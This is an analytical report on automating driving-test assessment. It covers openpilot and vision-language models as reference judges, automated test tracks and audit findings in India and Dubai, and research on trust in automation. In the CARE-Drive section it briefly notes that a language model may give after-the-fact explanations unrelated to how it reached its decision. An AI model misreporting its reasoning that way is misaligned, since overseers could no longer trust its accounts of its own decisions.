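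An AI examiner can also misidentify the manoeuvre the candidate made. In his thesis, Driessen reports a method that detected 89% of lane changes from GPS data. Its false alarm rate was 3% on straight motorways and 10% on more complex roads with curves and exits. In a driving test, a false alarm could easily lead the AI to fault a candidate for not checking the mirrors before a lane change that never happened.

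Driessen concludes that such measures can reveal patterns across many drivers but are not enough to assess one person fairly. They could also make driving worse, because some learners who know that hard braking lowers their score may hesitate to brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### An automated driver as the reference

An assessor can compare a driver's actions with what a competent driver would have done in the same place, instead of applying a fixed limit. In the early 1990s, the Dutch psychologist John Michon's GIDS project (Generic Intelligent Driver Support) explored using a computer to generate that standard. Developers of automated cars now make the reverse comparison, checking their software's plans against what human drivers did.

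Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment of Human Driving Behavior*, used openpilot, open-source software that can steer, accelerate and brake a car while a person supervises. The first author drove towards a T-junction in a simulator, aiming for 50 km/h, in three scenarios:

- **Calm:** Two stationary buses block the road, and the driver brakes gradually.
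- **Aggressive:** The same buses block the road, but the driver keeps going and brakes hard at the last moment.
- **Surprise:** The road is clear until a bus comes out from behind a high wall and turns across the driver's path without giving way. The driver brakes hard.

A limit on deceleration would treat the last two as the same fault. To tell them apart, the researchers fed openpilot the video and the car's speed, steering and pedal data, as if it were watching the drive live. Its neural network takes the previous five seconds into account and produces a recommended speed. The measure of disagreement is

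disagreement = recommended speed − actual speed

If the driver is doing 50 km/h and the system recommends 30, the disagreement is −20 km/h, meaning the system would already be slowing down.

In the aggressive scenario, openpilot recommended slowing for the buses while the driver kept up speed, which produced a large negative disagreement. In the surprise scenario, it recommended braking only when the bus appeared, at about the time the driver braked, and there was no large negative peak. The calm scenario produced some disagreement, but less than the aggressive one.

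This answers one part of the examiners' objection well, because the same hard stop is assessed differently depending on what was visible beforehand. But the demonstration was very small. One person drove all three scenarios and knew what each was meant to show. There was no cutoff for how much disagreement counts as a fault, and no examiner judged the drives.

The surprise scenario also leaves some doubt about what good driving would have been. A high wall hid the side road. The bus should have given way, but an examiner might still expect a driver to slow down before a junction they can't see into. Openpilot did not recommend slowing down, so its recommendation matched the behaviour of a driver who failed to anticipate the danger.

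Anticipation is a large part of what examiners mean by traffic insight. If a ball rolls into the road and the reference system reacts only once a child appears, a driver who slows down for the ball would match the system less closely than one who doesn't.

### When the reference is wrong

Driessen and colleagues accept that an automated driving system can misidentify objects, misread a situation or recommend the wrong speed. They argue that it doesn't have to be perfect, because its occasional errors will even out over a long period, while a careless driver will keep disagreeing with it.

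This argument is reasonable for insurers but much weaker for a driving test. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of a good driver's braking events and flags 10% of a careless driver's. Over 5,000 braking events, the good driver would get about 250 flags, give or take 15, and the careless driver about 500, give or take 21, so they would be easy to tell apart. A driving test might contain 50 braking events. The good driver would then get 2.5 flags on average, give or take 1.5, and the careless driver 5, give or take 2, so many good drivers would get more flags than many careless ones.

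Some errors don't average out, however long the recording is. If the system tends to brake too late for cyclists, its braking will differ from that of every candidate who brakes for them in good time. Candidates who meet many cyclists will then score lower than equally good candidates who meet none.

The researchers suggest using several automated systems as a committee. If three systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority verdict will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they were trained on similar data and err in the same situations, the majority verdict could be wrong nearly 10% of the time. An authority would have to measure how often the systems are wrong together.

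Automated drivers may also be a poor model for learners. In his thesis, Driessen points out that they may be too cautious in situations that require some assertiveness, such as merging into heavy traffic. A candidate who merged confidently and safely could look reckless by comparison.

Driessen and colleagues ask whether an expert driver or an AI should have the final say on what counts as good driving. For a driving test, the licensing authority should have the final say, and it already publishes its standard. Openpilot's code is public, but the values its neural network learned in training are not. If an authority relied on such a network, an update by the manufacturer could change what candidates needed to do to pass.

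A more modest use avoids some of these problems. The software could flag each hard stop with a simple limit, then use the automated driver to check whether there was an earlier reason to slow down. The automated driver's errors would affect only the flagged stops. But this check would miss a candidate who passed a cyclist much too closely without braking. Openpilot also plans steering and lane changes, which could provide a reference for such cases, but the study compared only speed.

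### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model doesn't have to drive, and an assessor could in principle ask it about anything in a scene that matters.

Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, studied one of the first such models available to the public. They used 210 photographs taken from a moving car on German roads. Around 650 people had already rated each photograph from 0 to 10 for how risky the situation would seem to a driver.

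The researchers gave GPT-4V four randomly chosen photographs at a time and averaged its scores over many repetitions. Besides risk, they asked about stress, difficulty, comfort and other qualities, and the wording made a large difference. Scores for how confident a driver would feel had a correlation of −0.76 with the human risk ratings, while the correlation for traffic density was 0.42. Combining the answers to 24 prompts gave a correlation of 0.78.

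GPT-4V alone reached 0.78, and adding the number of people in the picture, the size of the detected objects and the speed of the car raised this to 0.83. Driessen's thesis later gives 0.83 as the accuracy of the model's own predictions, but that figure includes the added variables. The older method, which used object detection and the car's speed without GPT-4V, had already reached 0.75.

For 2023, this was an impressive result from a model not trained for the task. But GPT-4V rated scenes, not drivers. A crowded crossing looks risky whether the driver approaches it slowly or much too fast, and the model had no information about the car's speed. The human ratings were also impressions of risk that were not checked against crashes.

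Scene ratings could still give context for judging a driver. In these photographs, the car's speed correlated at −0.63 with the human ratings, because people slow down where the road looks dangerous. Software could learn how fast good drivers usually go through scenes with a given rating, then flag a candidate who goes much faster. The study did not test this, and the result would depend on whether the model detected the one detail that mattered in a scene.

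Its scoring method would also need to change before anyone used it in a driving test. The researchers adjusted each score relative to the other three photographs in the same group, and GPT-4V often gave the first photograph the lowest score. Random mixing evens this out in an experiment, but a candidate's test result mustn't depend on whose drives the computer scored alongside theirs.

Driessen and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4V had trouble identifying the state of traffic lights, locating other road users and doing simple counting. An examiner who made such mistakes could not assess drivers reliably. But GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its weaknesses are poor evidence about current models.

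### Newer models, and whether they respond to context

*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to label dashcam images as a step towards assessing elderly drivers. For comparison, two experienced drivers labelled images independently. They rated traffic density, for example, on a four-point scale.

Both raters had relatively cautious driving styles, so a system that matched their judgements might mark down candidates whose driving an examiner would accept. Two raters are also too few to show how much competent drivers normally disagree.

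The study set GPT-4o to vary its answers as little as possible, whereas Driessen and colleagues averaged many varied answers from GPT-4V. They warn that a model which repeats the same answer only appears consistent, because slightly different wording in the question may produce another answer. A licensing authority should therefore run the same recording twice and also rephrase the question to see whether any verdicts change.

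In *CARE-Drive* (2026), Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues looked more directly at context by testing whether a vision-language model's decisions change when the reasons for them change. In their scenario, a car was stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road with double solid lines, and the model had to choose whether to overtake or stay behind.

The researchers ran the model with and without an explicit list of human considerations, such as safety and fairness to other road users. They then changed the circumstances one by one, including how soon an oncoming car would arrive, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, and how long the car had been following the cyclist. They used decisions recommended by experts as the reference.

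Spelling out the considerations changed the model's decisions significantly and brought them closer to the experts' recommendations, but some circumstances influenced the model more than others. The agreement is also partly due to the design, because the researchers first chose the model and prompting method that agreed best with the experts.

This suggests that a model grading a driving test should work from the authority's written standard, such as the Dutch driving procedure, instead of a general idea of good driving. Researchers could also test whether the model applies that standard. In the British example of a candidate pulling out of a junction, the grade depends on whether the candidate looked and whether anyone had to act to avoid a collision. Researchers could change only those facts, keeping the car's path the same, and check that the grade changes with them. They could then change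 something irrelevant, such as the car's colour, and check that the grade stays the same.

This kind of test is especially important because vision-language models can produce fluent explanations of their decisions. Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a language model may produce its explanation after the fact, with little connection to how it reached the answer. Training a model on explanations that people wrote after watching driving videos doesn't remove this doubt, because the model may only learn what good explanations sound like.

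An explanation can still be useful to the candidate. If a model's explanation is that they didn't look left at the second roundabout, they can check this on the video, but the video can't show whether the missed look caused the fail. The authority needs to know this to find out whether something improper, such as the candidate's accent, affected the result. Human examiners' stated reasons may also differ from what influenced them, but the authority can test a model much more easily, by rerunning it with one fact changed.

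None of these studies had a model assess a complete on-road test and compared its verdict with an examiner's. GPT-4V rated still photographs, GPT-4o labelled dashcam images, and the model in the cyclist experiment decided how a car should drive. The studies show that such models can make some use of context, but they don't show how often a model would wrongly pass or fail a learner.

Judging a whole drive requires much more than labelling individual images correctly. A candidate may check a mirror, wait two seconds and then move out, so the system has to connect events recorded at different times and by different cameras. It also has to decide whether a late brake early in the drive and a missed glance near the end reflect the same weakness.

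### Choosing the next road

None of these three approaches re-tests a suspected weakness, whereas a Dutch examiner can do so by changing the route. In the aggressive drive at the CBR, for example, the candidate's style became most obvious in the village, and a route with more villages would have exposed it better.

A computer could choose the route using statistics like those Driessen and colleagues calculated after each drive, such as speed limits and the number of sharp curves, because it could read these from a map beforehand. Deciding how much re-testing is enough would be harder.

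Suppose that competent candidates mishandle 10% of roundabouts and substandard ones 40%, and that a candidate is equally likely to be either. If they mishandle the first roundabout, the odds that they are substandard rise to

0.40 / 0.10 = 4 to 1, or 80%

Each roundabout they then handle well multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.90, or two thirds. After three good ones, the probability is still 54%, and it takes seven to bring it below 20%. A single mistake can therefore require a lot of extra evidence, and a 35-minute test leaves little time for seven more roundabouts alongside the rest of the test.

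The scoring would also have to allow for the number of attempts. In this example, a competent candidate has a 10% chance of making a mistake at one roundabout, but a 34% chance of making at least one at four. If one mistake meant a fail, a computer that sent candidates to more roundabouts would fail more of them, even if they drove no worse.

A planner can send the candidate to a roundabout, but it can't arrange for a cyclist to be there. It could use live traffic data to find busier roads, though an examiner who knows the area can do much the same. Its advantage over the examiner would be keeping track of exactly how much evidence it has on each skill. None of the experiments above tested this, because the researchers scored their material after it was recorded or gave the model a fixed scene.

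### Candidates who behave only while watched

The kinematic measures worked best on the aggressive candidate, the type least likely to appear in a real test. An actor following a role sheet can spend 43% of a drive over the speed limit, but a person who wants a licence will probably keep to the limit for half an hour, even if they speed afterwards. Driessen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the argument that a driving test measures skill more than style.

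Replacing the examiner with a camera wouldn't change this, since candidates would know the camera was there. A better model wouldn't help much either. If a candidate drives well for the whole test, the recording contains no bad driving, although it may contain weak hints such as impatience behind a slow vehicle. Failing someone on such hints would punish them for something they hadn't done.

The alternative is to monitor new drivers for months with telematics, since most people would struggle to stay on their best behaviour for that long. But this would turn a test into surveillance, and Driessen warns of systems so strict that they log every small departure from ideal driving. An authority could reasonably decide that the test should establish whether people can drive safely, and leave the police to deal with people who can drive safely but don't.

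## Automated tests in official use

Licensing offices in India and the United Arab Emirates already use automated tests that pass or fail drivers without an examiner's decision, all on closed tracks. Their reasons differ from those of the Dutch examiners, who wanted data to explain a fail to a candidate who disputed it. In several Indian states, auditors have found signs that offices licensed people without seeing them drive.

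### Licences without a test

In the summer of 2024, India's national auditors visited five district transport offices in Bihar on driving test days. Applicants had booked 903 slots, but the auditors saw only ten people turn up, nine of whom passed. The licensing database recorded 856 passes for those days. The auditors concluded in *Functioning of District Transport Offices in Bihar* (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, 2025) that the offices had licensed 847 people who never appeared. The state's transport department replied that it had kept an attendance register and that one day's attendance proved little. The auditors rejected this because no office they visited could produce attendance records.

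The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Issuance, Renewal and Cancellation of Licences* reports that one inspector in Uttarakhand could hold at most 39 tests in a working day, but offices had logged up to 628. The state government explained that inspectors sometimes worked late and that staff entered results a day late when the server failed. A one-day backlog might explain a doubled count, but not one 16 times the maximum.

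The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Transport Department* reports that Meghalaya's database had no driving test details for 15.4% of the licences issued over five years. IANS's *Licence to kill?* reported an audit finding that one Mumbai office may have issued 76,000 licences in a year based on fake tests.

A machine could easily improve on this. Suppose that 100 people apply and half of them drive well enough. An office that licenses everybody passes 50 substandard drivers. A mediocre machine might wrongly pass 10 of them and wrongly fail 10 competent drivers. It would be right only 80 times in 100, which is worse than the agreement between two Swedish examiners, but it would stop 40 of the substandard drivers the office now licenses. Such a machine could reasonably be welcome in Bihar, but not in the Netherlands, where examiners do hold the tests.

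Much of the gain would also come from making sure that the right person turns up and drives. A face scan and a camera can do that even if a human examiner judges the drive. The auditors advised Bihar to confirm attendance, for example by facial recognition, and then to test people properly, but they didn't say that a computer had to reach the verdict.

Automating the tests for some vehicles also leaves the tests for others unchanged. Patna, Bihar's capital, has an automated centre for cars and two-wheelers, but an inspector still tested drivers of heavy vehicles on the road outside. On the day the auditors visited, ten people had booked a heavy-vehicle test. The inspector tested one of them, but all ten got a licence.

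### Dehradun and Mohali

Dehradun, the capital of Uttarakhand, adopted HAMS, Microsoft Research India's phone-based system, in July 2019. The candidate drives alone on a track. The software follows the car and looks for mirror checks, as ALT did in the research trials. It also assesses driving on a roundabout, confirms that the driver is the person who booked the test, and checks the seat belt. Motown India's *Working of HAMS* also lists kerb hits. The system then works out the score and the verdict.

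HAMS therefore checks the candidate's identity, observes and judges the driving, and explains much of the result in place of an examiner. Nobody sits beside the candidate to calm them down or to brake. Dehradun can do without a human verdict partly because the test takes place entirely on the track, without the traffic that makes driving difficult to judge.

Candidates get a detailed report within minutes, and those who disagree with it can watch a video of their drive. Microsoft says the video lets them check whether the test was fair, but describes no procedure for changing the result. If an official could overturn verdicts after watching the video, a human would again be judging the drive, but only for candidates who complained. This would correct some false fails but hardly any false passes, because people who pass have no reason to complain.

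Microsoft, the developer, reported more than 10,000 tests by 15 February 2021, with an accuracy of 98%. It put the pass rate at 54%, compared with over 90% under manual testing. The national auditors later confirmed that Dehradun was using an automated track, the only one among the four offices they examined in the state. They checked whether the offices had the right facilities, but did not compare the automated verdicts with any others.

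Mohali, in Punjab, started using HAMS in May 2025, after a long delay. According to The Tribune's *2 years on, automated driving test track awaits AI-based tech*, the state had planned to try the system there before extending it to all 32 of its test centres. Applicants go through iris scans and facial recognition at several points, to prevent them from sending a better driver in their place. A phone in the car checks whether they stop where they should, keep to their lane, manage the slope and stay on the track. The app produces the pass or fail result by itself.

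Between 9 May 2025 and 9 March 2026, 5,457 of the 13,072 candidates who took the test passed (42%), according to official data cited in Hindustan Times' *Under AI watch, driving licence tests in Mohali shift into stricter gear*. The article quotes the head of the HAMS project as promising "complete accuracy", but gives no error rate and mentions no appeal. The Tribune's *Punjab* reported that the pass rate for cars had already fallen to 40% after the first four months.

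### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

On 29 September 2026, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) announced a new version of its Smart Test System for yard tests in light vehicles. The software calculates the result without human intervention, according to WAM (2026), the state news agency. It recognises the learner's face, locates the car to within two centimetres, and monitors mirror checks, blind-spot checks and hand position on the wheel. Dutch examiners had shown very little interest in posture and might well have dropped the check on hand position.

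Unlike HAMS in Dehradun, as Microsoft describes it, the Dubai system can also apply the brakes if it predicts a collision. As with an examiner's use of the dual controls, braking by mistake could lose marks for a candidate who was in full control. The RTA didn't explain in its announcement how an automatic stop affects the result.

After the test, candidates can replay their route on an interactive 3D map that marks each major and minor error. Instructors can use the same data to plan further lessons, Gulf News reported. The map resembles the explanation aid that almost all the Dutch examiners wanted, but it explains a verdict the computer has reached. A candidate who thinks the map is wrong still has no obvious next step. Khaleej Times' *Failed your driving test?* (2026) covers the review of errors at some length but doesn't describe a way to appeal.

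All three reports rest on the same announcement, and the system is too new to have produced useful results. The two-centimetre figure is the accuracy of the car's position, which is little evidence of how often the verdict is right. The RTA says the system is designed to work consistently by day and night and in different weather. The authority would have to publish the system's errors under each of these conditions to show this.

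In neighbouring Abu Dhabi, the yard test also runs without an examiner in the car, while staff watch from a control room. The verdict is fully automated if the staff can only stop the car, but if they can change a result before it counts, the test is at level 6 of Sheridan's scale, at least formally.

### What a fall in the pass rate can mean

Officials and developers often treat the lower pass rate as proof that the machine judges better. Mohali's transport officer called it "a clear indication" of a more rigorous test, and Microsoft drew the same conclusion about Dehradun. But at least four different changes could produce the same fall. Suppose that 100 people take each test, and that the old test passed 90 and the new one passes 54:

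| What changed | Who meets the standard | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine catches what examiners missed | 54 | Passed those 54 and 36 others by mistake | Passes the right 54 |
| Bribery stopped | 54 | Passed those 54 and 36 others who paid | Passes the right 54 |
| The standard rose | 90 by the old standard, 54 by the new | Passed the right 90 | Passes the right 54 |
| The machine makes mistakes | 90 | Passed the right 90 | Fails 36 competent drivers |

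The pass rates are identical in all four rows. In the second row, an honest human examiner would have achieved as much as the machine. In the fourth, the machine has made the test much worse. A real office could easily have a mix of all four, and nobody can work out the proportions from the pass rate.

The auditors in Bihar favoured something like the second explanation. They compared Patna's automated centre, which passed 87% of candidates over about three years, with the manual offices, which passed nearly everyone. They attributed the difference to candidates in Patna having to be present, because the system records their faces throughout the test. If they are right, the lower pass rate has little to do with how well the machine judges driving.

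The manual figure of over 90% may not be a pass rate in the usual sense. If many of those people never drove, it is the share of applications that an office approved. Any real test, with or without a computer, would then naturally pass fewer people.

A pass rate of about half is not unusual for human examiners either. In the British repeat-test study, 37% of candidates passed the first test, and about half of first-time applicants passed California's new road test. Mohali's 42% pass rate is therefore believable for an honest test of learners, but it doesn't show that the right candidates passed.

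Other automated tracks in India have had very different pass rates. At Karnal, in Haryana, 1,381 of 3,120 applicants (44%) passed in the first twelve weeks, as Arora reported in *The Tribune*. Deccan Chronicle's *High-Tech Driving Tests Leave Aspirants Stunned* reports that only 150 of 3,544 car candidates passed on a sensor track in Andhra Pradesh. The newspaper gives this as 2.62%, but its counts work out to 4.2%.

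| Track | Period | Tested | Passed | Pass rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, cars | Not given | 3,544 | 150 | 4% | Deccan Chronicle |
| Mohali | May 2025 to March 2026 | 13,072 | 5,457 | 42% | Hindustan Times |
| Karnal, cars | 2 June to 21 August | 3,120 | 1,381 | 44% | Arora |
| Dehradun | July 2019 to February 2021 | Over 10,000 | Not given | 54% | Microsoft |
| Patna, cars and two-wheelers | July 2021 to March 2022 | 8,212 | 5,702 | 69% | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
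| Patna, cars and two-wheelers | April 2022 to March 2023 | 32,467 | 29,032 | 89% | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |
| Patna, cars and two-wheelers | April 2023 to March 2024 | 51,005 | 44,859 | 88% | Comptroller and Auditor General of India |

The same national rules set out what a driving test must cover in all these places, but pass rates range from 4% to 89%. Learners in Andhra Pradesh may be worse prepared than those in Patna, but probably not by that much. The gap probably has more to do with how each track is laid out, what its software counts as a fault, and how many faults a candidate is allowed.

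The transport officer in Andhra Pradesh blamed the candidates, saying that sensors determine who passes and that many applicants ignore signs, signals and lanes. He may be right about many of them, but if 96% of candidates fail, the authority should at least check whether the track penalizes acceptable driving. It could give the same test to licensed drivers with good records. If most of them also failed, poor preparation would be an unlikely explanation. Tirupati, in the same state, uses 21 cameras and 300 sensors. Deccan Chronicle's *Automated driving tests raise safety standards; pass rate falls* also treats the falling pass rate there as a sign that only skilled drivers get through.

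Even a real fall in the pass rate may not keep many people off the road. Suppose that every candidate has a 54% chance of passing and that each attempt is independent. Then

share who pass within three attempts = 1 − 0.46³ = 0.90

After three attempts, the new test would have licensed as large a share of applicants as the old one did on the first. In practice, the share would be lower, because weak candidates fail repeatedly and some people give up. Retakes can still be worthwhile if people practise in between, but if they mostly just try again and hope for better luck, the test delays their licences without making them better drivers.

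### How Patna changed its pass rule

Patna's pass rate rose by about 20 percentage points between its first period and its second, probably in part because officials relaxed the pass criteria. When the centre opened in July 2021, candidates had to pass every segment of the test. In August, the district transport office asked for easier criteria because the strict conditions had reduced the number of applicants who came. In September, a committee recommended adding up marks across the segments, and the centre adopted this. A candidate now needs 60 marks out of 100 and can pass even after failing a segment completely.

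The auditors found that some people had passed with zero marks for the uphill section or for reversing through an S-bend. The transport department denied relaxing any rules, pointing out that everyone who passed had reached the minimum total mark. But the auditors were referring to a different rule, the national requirement that a driver be able to do each of these things.

It can be reasonable to let good driving make up for bad, as Dutch examiners do whenever they form an overall picture of a drive. But an examiner can decide that one weakness is too dangerous to outweigh. When marks are simply added up, good parking can make up for a missed hill start, even though a driver who can't restart on a slope may roll back into the car behind.

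The new rule may not explain the whole rise. The first period included some weeks under the old rule and some months under the new one. The number of candidates also roughly quadrupled the next year, and later applicants may have learned what to expect. But the Patna case shows that people still control an automated verdict through its settings. A small change to the pass rule can affect thousands of candidates, whereas a lenient examiner affects only the candidates they test.

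Auditors checked the results of 283 car tests in Patna and found that 152 successful candidates had exactly 70 marks. If each segment carries a fixed number of marks that a candidate either gets or loses, many people who fail the same difficult segment will end up with the same total. But a default score, or somebody entering results by hand, would produce much the same pattern. Neither the auditors nor the state explained the results. The auditors also watched 23 people take the test, and 17 (74%) passed. The recorded pass rate was 88%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

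### What 98% accuracy could mean

If 100 people take the Dehradun test and 98 verdicts are right, two are wrong. With 54 people passing, the two errors could fall in very different places:

- If 56 candidates meet the standard, the machine could pass 54 of them and fail the other two. It makes two false fails and no false passes.
- If 52 candidates meet the standard, the machine could pass all of them and two others. It makes two false passes and no false fails.

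Over 10,000 tests, the first machine would make 200 competent drivers retake the test, while the second would license 200 substandard drivers. Both have the same accuracy and pass rate, but an authority that cares mainly about road safety would much prefer the first.

A machine can also be highly accurate without assessing anyone's driving. On the track in Andhra Pradesh, a machine that failed every car candidate would agree with the official result 96% of the time. If 98 of 100 candidates were competent, a machine that passed everyone would be 98% accurate but would miss both incompetent drivers.

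Even the worse of the two machines at Dehradun would be very good if the verdicts used to check its accuracy were sound. Microsoft doesn't say where those verdicts came from, which matters even more because two examiners in Sweden agreed on only 93% of drives.

The machine can't have agreed with the old manual results 98% of the time, because it passes far fewer people. If manual testing would have passed 90 of 100 people and the machine passes 54 of the same 100, the two agree most often when all 54 are among the 90. They then agree on 54 passes and 10 fails, or 64 verdicts out of 100.

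Staff may instead have watched the videos to check whether the software had applied its own rules correctly. This would be useful, but it would only show that the software had followed its rules, which might still fail good drivers. The check would also be much weaker if staff saw the computer's verdict first, as the instructors did in the Dutch simulator study.

The 98% could also refer to single manoeuvres. Suppose that a test has five manoeuvres and the software assesses each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it gets all five right is

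0.98⁵ = 0.90

About one candidate in ten would then have at least one manoeuvre marked wrongly. Where failing one manoeuvre means failing the test, most errors in marking good drivers would wrongly fail them.

### Idle tracks and missing follow-ups

An automated track also has to keep running. Kerala spent 65 million rupees on nine automated tracks, but only two were working in January 2025, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *State Revenues for the period ended March 2024* (2026). Four had stopped because Keltron, which serviced them, withdrew in a payment dispute. Three never opened because the firm chosen to maintain them refused to sign the contract. The auditors also blamed faulty equipment, frequent downtime and poor maintenance.

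All seven offices kept testing people manually, but manual testing had problems too. The auditors visited ten offices in the state and found that none had the required parking track or recorded its tests on video, although the state had ordered recording from April 2012. An authority that automates its tests still needs examiners and a sound manual procedure for when the machine fails. Examiners who rarely give tests may lose the skill, which would make the fallback worse.

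Automation removes one opportunity for fraud, because there is no examiner to bribe. But people still register the candidates' faces, set the limits, maintain the software and send the results to the licensing database. In Bihar's offices with manual tests, the weak point was the database, which accepted passes for people who had not driven. An automated track would offer little protection if staff could still enter a pass by hand.

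Crash records would be a better test of these systems than pass rates. Kerala's auditors argue that driver quality is critical because drivers were at fault in 78% of the state's accidents in 2022–23. That is a reason to care about testing, but it doesn't show that drivers who passed on an automated track crash less often.

Kerala could compare the accident records of drivers who passed at its two offices with working automated tracks with those of drivers who passed at manual ones. The tracks opened in 2012 and 2013, so thousands of people have probably been driving for years after passing on them. The auditors had already matched police accident data to vehicle records, and found 197 accidents involving vehicles whose fitness certificates had expired. The state could match accidents to driving licences in a similar way. It would need to allow for how much people in each group drive and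 on what roads. No such comparison appears to exist for any automated track.

Appeals to someone with the power to overturn a verdict would help to reveal false fails. The figures published for Dehradun, Mohali and Patna include passes and fails, but not how many candidates disputed their results or how many of those candidates were right.

### Who decides the drive in traffic

No authority has clearly documented an on-road test in which a computer alone decides the verdict. The word "automated" can be misleading. In the United States, for example, the technology company IDEMIA advertises automated scoring for road tests that gives an immediate pass or fail. IDEMIA's *RoadTest* describes the product as a tablet that replaces paper forms and manual addition. The tablet presumably automates only the arithmetic, and an examiner still decides what counts as a fault.

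Taiwan's rules leave the scoring to a human examiner, not a computer. The examiner sits beside the candidate and is responsible only for assessing the drive, not supervising it. If the candidate loses more than 30 points and the examiner announces a fail, the candidate must stop somewhere safe and move to the back seat. The rules, in the Taipei City Government's *考驗規定、道路駕駛考驗用車保險保額及標識牌*, also allow sound and video recording as evidence in disputes and accidents.

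In South Korea, 김, 이 and 양 (2017) propose going further. *Realization of a Automatic Grading System for Driver's License Test* describes a unit in the car that grades the drive from GPS, sensor data and the driver's use of the controls. They write that the test should cover overall driving ability, obedience to the rules and judgement of the situation. Those inputs are best suited to checking obedience to the rules. They can reveal speeding or a failure to indicate, but not whether a gap in traffic was safe. The proposal also doesn't show that Korean examiners have handed over the verdict to such a system.

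China sets the content and standards of its driving exam nationally, as the Beijing Municipal Government's *Exams* (2020) explains, and tests driving skills on a closed course as a separate subject. Uniform rules would make it easier to introduce the same scoring software everywhere. They don't determine whether a computer or an examiner makes the final decision in the road test, and it is unclear how they divide the work in practice.

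Candidates in Kerala first take a test on an H-shaped track, which determines whether they are fit to go on the road. They then take a second test in traffic, for which the state prescribes checklists. The auditors recommend fully automating driving tests across the state, but the tracks Kerala has bought could at most automate the first test, and no system in official use elsewhere has been shown to replace the examiner in the second.

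## How trust in an automated judgement is gained and lost

How much people trust a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. Indian licensing offices rely on automated track tests without good public evidence that the verdicts are right, while Dutch examiners doubted an automated on-road test that nobody had built. Neither attitude is much evidence of how well such systems work.

Psychologists have studied this gap mainly in people who make forecasts, take advice or supervise machines. None of the experiments below involved a driving test, so their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to examiners.

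### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is behaviour. The two usually go together, but an examiner might trust a system and have no time to consult it, or distrust it and follow it because the rules require it. Counting how often examiners accept automated verdicts therefore wouldn't measure their trust in the system.

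Trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

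An examiner's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose a system judges parking correctly 99% of the time and merging correctly 81% of the time. An examiner who believes it is right 90% of the time at both will check too much of the parking and too little of the merging. The examiner's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it does not differ between the system's functions. Trust should also change with conditions, for example when darkness makes a gaze camera less accurate.

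Lee and See group the grounds for trust under three headings:

- **Performance:** what the system does, including its record of reliability.
- **Process:** how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- **Purpose:** why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Trust tends to be stronger when it rests on several of these grounds rather than one. Examiners who think the real purpose of the system is to cut staff could resist it even if the licensing authority published an excellent accuracy figure, and more such figures would not address their worry.

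People also rely on others in deciding what to trust. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Most examiners would never test an automated system themselves. They would judge it by who had approved it and what colleagues said about it, so one vivid story about a wrong verdict could influence many people who had never seen the system make a mistake.

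### After people see a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, of what happens when people watch an imperfect system at work. In one, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

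The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers. Another made 15 predictions themselves and saw the answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

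Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People's confidence in themselves varied much less. It averaged 2.70 among those who had seen nothing and 2.47 among those who had seen their own mistakes, a difference that could be due to chance.

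Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. They found it again when people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task in which the human predictions had nearly twice as much error as the model's, and got the same result when they repeated that study with 1,036 people. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, although people seemed more willing to bet on the model against somebody else than against themselves. Examiners would be choosing between the system and their own judgement, the situation in which people seemed less willing to bet on the model.

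The effect of seeing a model make mistakes is easy to exaggerate. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right. Of these, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% still chose it if they had seen it make mistakes.

Inflated expectations may also have contributed. People who had seen none of the model's predictions expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Those who had seen its predictions lowered their estimate to about 15. This was closer, but they often failed to ask whether the model was better than they were, which was what mattered for their pay. An authority that promises "complete accuracy", as the head of the HAMS project did in Mohali, risks the same disappointment. It would do better to publish the machine's error rate alongside the examiners'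 before anyone sees a wrong verdict.

These results apply to driving tests only to a limited extent because the prediction task was extremely hard. Even the model came within five percentiles of the correct answer less than a fifth of the time, so participants repeatedly saw it miss. A driving system with that record would never reach official use, and examiners would see mistakes much less often from a system that did.

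The participants also learned the right answers, whereas an examiner would usually see only that the machine disagreed. Suppose that an examiner and a machine are equally good and disagree on 7% of drives, as pairs of Swedish examiners did. A Dutch examiner who holds 37 tests a week would then have two or three disagreements a week with the machine. About half would be the examiner's own errors, but the examiner could blame the machine for all of them and so think it was wrong about twice as often as it was.

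Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare people and models on particular skills. Participants thought that the model weighed information more consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Examiners, however, can hardly learn from mistakes they never hear about. In the task about students, participants also thought people were better at spotting exceptions, which is close to the Dutch examiners' argument about grey cases.

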